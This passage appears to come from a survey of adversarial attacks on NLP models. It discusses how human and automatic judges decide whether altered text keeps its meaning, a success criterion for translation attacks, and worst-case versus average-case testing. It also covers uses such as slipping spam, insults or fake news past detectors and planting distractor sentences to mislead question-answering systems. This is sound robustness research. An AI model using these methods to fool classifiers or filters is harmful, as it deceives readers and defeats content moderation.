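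Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's altered reviews the original label, about the same share as for unaltered reviews. This is compatible with the findings of Hauser and colleagues, because a review can lose several exact meanings and still be plainly negative. A test of a sentiment classifier only requires the sentiment to survive, so the standard of Hauser and colleagues is too strict for that purpose. It is closer to the right one for a plagiarist, who needs the content to survive. BAE does badly on both measures, and people gave only 55.4% of its texts the original label.

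In *Adversarial GLUE*, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the generated examples because they failed to fool other models or changed too many words. Of the examples that people then saw, roughly half to two thirds failed, either because the five labels didn't agree well enough or because the majority chose a new label. That failure rate is high, but it is lower than the figure Wang and colleagues give when they write that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people.

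The judges' instructions can greatly change the result. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a shared task on fooling text classifiers. Official judges decided that only 11% of its examples preserved the meaning. The entrants reviewed a sample themselves and found that about half introduced false information, as when "professional athlete" became "professional maid", and another 10% failed for other reasons, which left about 40% acceptable.

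Lenient rules make an attack look stronger. Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler required, among other things, that each new word's vector be very close to the old one's. It fooled BERT on 5.3% of a set of business reviews, compared with 74.6% when that rule was removed. Under the same rules, the 2018 attack's search found slightly more adversarial examples than TextFooler's, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's search had seemed better when the two attacks followed different rules.

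Newer attacks use language models to write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that its examples look natural, stay close to the original meaning and also fool models not used in the attack. Papers on the earlier attacks made similar claims, so these examples need independent checks too.

### Why translation needs its own test

A translation should change with the wording of its source, including in many cases where a classifier's answer should stay the same. If someone changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a good system will produce a very different translation, and comparing it with the old reference will show a large loss that doesn't indicate a translation error.

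That example comes from Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, who propose that an adversarial example for translation should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. To measure the damage to the output, they compute

d = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t)

where y is the human translation of the original sentence, t is the system's translation of it, and t′ is the system's translation of the altered sentence. The function s measures similarity from 0 to 1. If t′ is no worse than t, d is 0. With x for the original source and x′ for the altered one, the attack succeeds if

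s(x, x′) + d > 1

To count as successful, an attack has to destroy more of the meaning in the translation than in the source. Either people or a program can assign the similarity scores used to measure this. Michel and colleagues mostly used chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Its scores correlated better with human ratings of altered French sentences than BLEU's did (0.59 versus 0.42).

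In one example, the French source means roughly "They reinvest it directly by bringing more lawsuits". The attack misspelled three words, including "directement", which became "dierctement". A French reader would still understand the sentence, but the system's output shrank to the French words "de plus". The source similarity was 0.81 and the damage was 0.84, for a sum of 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded.

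Another example from Michel and colleagues shows how the automatic score can go wrong. The source sentence is "It was in July 1969", with two words misspelled. The system had translated the original correctly, but it translated the misspelled version as "This is. in 1969", omitting the month. Because the sentence is short, the two misspellings lowered its similarity to 0.54, although it is still easy to read. The damage score was 0 because the faulty translation happened to share as many characters with the reference as the correct one had. They therefore list the attack as unsuccessful, but a human judge would probably have called it a success.

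The criterion would probably reject one of the earlier examples, from the latent search against Google Translate, in which the search changed a sitting couple to a standing one. The search for dropped verbs also changed the source, so its examples could fail the criterion even though the omitted verbs are real errors. The criterion suits methods that compare the output with the original reference, but it can miss errors that appear only when the output is compared with the changed source.

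Whether character noise succeeds as an attack depends largely on how much of the meaning readers can recover. One swap per word cut Nematus's German BLEU score by 90%, so d is 0.90 if BLEU is the measure, and the attack succeeds if readers recover more than a tenth of the meaning. Full scrambling cut charCNN's score by 97%, but if readers can't understand the scrambled words at all, the source similarity is 0, the sum of source similarity and d stays below 1, and the attack fails.

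Michel and colleagues compared three kinds of gradient-guided attack, each changing three words per sentence. Only letter swaps consistently averaged above 1. For one French-to-English system, the scores were 1.10 for letter swaps, just under 1 for unrestricted word replacements and 0.93 for replacements by words with similar vectors. Letter swaps may have an advantage because chrF rewards shared characters.

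Training on invalid examples can also harm a system. When Michel and colleagues trained this system only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on ordinary French fell from 55.7 to 53.4, whereas with letter swaps it was 55.6. The unrestricted replacements probably taught the system to give the original translation for sentences whose meaning had changed.

### Worst case and average case

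A system's score also depends on how the test selects the altered inputs. A worst-case test, such as AddSent, takes the lowest score over several valid versions of an example, and an average-case test takes the mean.

AddAny and latent-space search test far more candidates for failures than AddSent does. AddOneSent and character noise change the text without using the system's response, so their scores estimate the system's average performance on text changed that way.

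The gap between the two can be very large. Suppose a system fails on one altered version in a thousand, independently each time. Trying five random versions would produce at least one failure 0.5% of the time, and trying 5,400, AddAny's limit, would produce one 99.5% of the time. AddAny would need fewer attempts because its search is guided. The same system could therefore work well for ordinary users and still fail nearly every time against an attacker who can keep trying.

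In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced the paragraphs in reading tests with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, which nobody wrote to fool a machine. They kept the questions whose answers still appeared in the text. The F1 scores of 16 models from the BERT family fell by at most 1.5% overall, and by at most 3.1% on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Wu and colleagues then selected the questions on which at least one of these models had gone from right to wrong. Larger language models also struggled with these questions, although they had not been used to select them, while people were hardly affected.

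The edits that caused errors were mostly ordinary improvements to the article, and some vandalism even helped the models. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that all the models got right, but in only 34.5% of those where a model failed.

Whether random misspellings count as "adversarial" depends on the definition. Jia and Liang's broad definition of an adversary covers a program that swaps letters, and Belinkov and Bisk present their noise as a black-box way to generate adversarial examples. But "adversarial" usually suggests a search for the changes that do the most harm, and Belinkov and Bisk's program doesn't search for them.

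It seems best to call a misspelled sentence adversarial if readers understand it but the system mistranslates it. The average score on misspelled text seems better treated as a measure of robustness to noise. This distinction hardly mattered for the fragile translation systems of 2017, but it matters more for systems trained on noise, because they can still fail on edits chosen using gradients.

### What the failures say about security

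A security test needs an attacker with a purpose, and that purpose determines which examples count. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a fake news story must get past a detector and still deceive its readers, so it has to carry the false message and seem to come from a person. In their study, people suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. Jia and Liang also treat resistance to attack, for tasks such as spam detection, as a separate goal from their own aim of measuring understanding.

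By this standard, AddOneSent is a plausible threat, because anyone who can add a sentence to a document could plant a false answer without access to the system that reads it. But the attacker would have to know the question in advance, and a human reader might notice the strange sentence. AddAny is less practical because it also needs thousands of queries. Latent-space search gives an attacker little control over the message, so a sentence that gets past a spam filter may no longer advertise the spammer's product.

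Misspelling takes the least effort of these attacks, and readers can usually still understand the message. Dyrmishi and colleagues left it out of their study because people notice it easily and spelling checkers can reverse it. Being noticed may not matter to a sender who only wants to get an insult past a filter. Belinkov and Bisk also tested Google's spelling checker and showed that checkers are less reliable than Dyrmishi and colleagues assumed.

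### What the failures say about understanding

Jia and Liang argue that a high SQuAD score doesn't show whether a model understands a passage or only matches words. To find out, a researcher needs inputs on which understanding and word matching lead to different answers. Such inputs may be rare in ordinary text, so someone has to make them. On this view, a distractor sentence about an NBC division of Central Park can be a valid test even though nobody would normally write it.

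Critics reply that strange inputs show little beyond how a model handles strange inputs. Zhao and colleagues raised this objection to gradient noise. Wu and colleagues extend it to carefully designed changes in text, and worry that researchers who study these changes will overlook the weaknesses that matter in practice.

Hauser and colleagues attribute the success of most word-replacement attacks to feeding the model poor data. They trained BERT on texts with similar random replacements, then combined its predictions for eight randomly altered copies of each input. TextFooler's success rate on news articles fell from 85% to 4%, while accuracy on the original articles fell by less than one percentage point. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attacks suggest.

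The two sides are partly answering different questions. Predicting how often a system will fail in use requires inputs that resemble those of its users, so the small losses on Wikipedia edits are more informative than AddAny's near-total success. An unusual input can be better than a typical one for finding out how a system reaches its answers, provided that people can still answer correctly and the error comes from a pattern the system also relies on to process ordinary text.

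AddOneSent meets both conditions fairly well, because it hardly misled people and several results trace the systems' errors to word matching. The evidence for AddAny is more mixed, because much of its effect depended on peculiarities of the system it attacked. Latent-space search often fails the first condition, because the system's new answer may be right.

Character noise raises a different difficulty, because a system that fails on it may not have misunderstood the text. A translation system that receives broken tokens may be like a person who can't make out smudged print. Belinkov and Bisk see a difference between people and machines here, because people can read scrambled words without special training. But charCNN succeeded after retraining, which suggests it had lacked experience with such words more than the ability to translate them.

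Retraining can help show whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because it hadn't seen similar examples, provided that the new test differs from the training data. Such a test showed that the retrained BiDAF hadn't learned to compare the distractor with the question. Wang and Bansal's more varied training worked better, but their system may still have learned only to recognise the kinds of substitution that AddSent makes, rather than to compare meanings.
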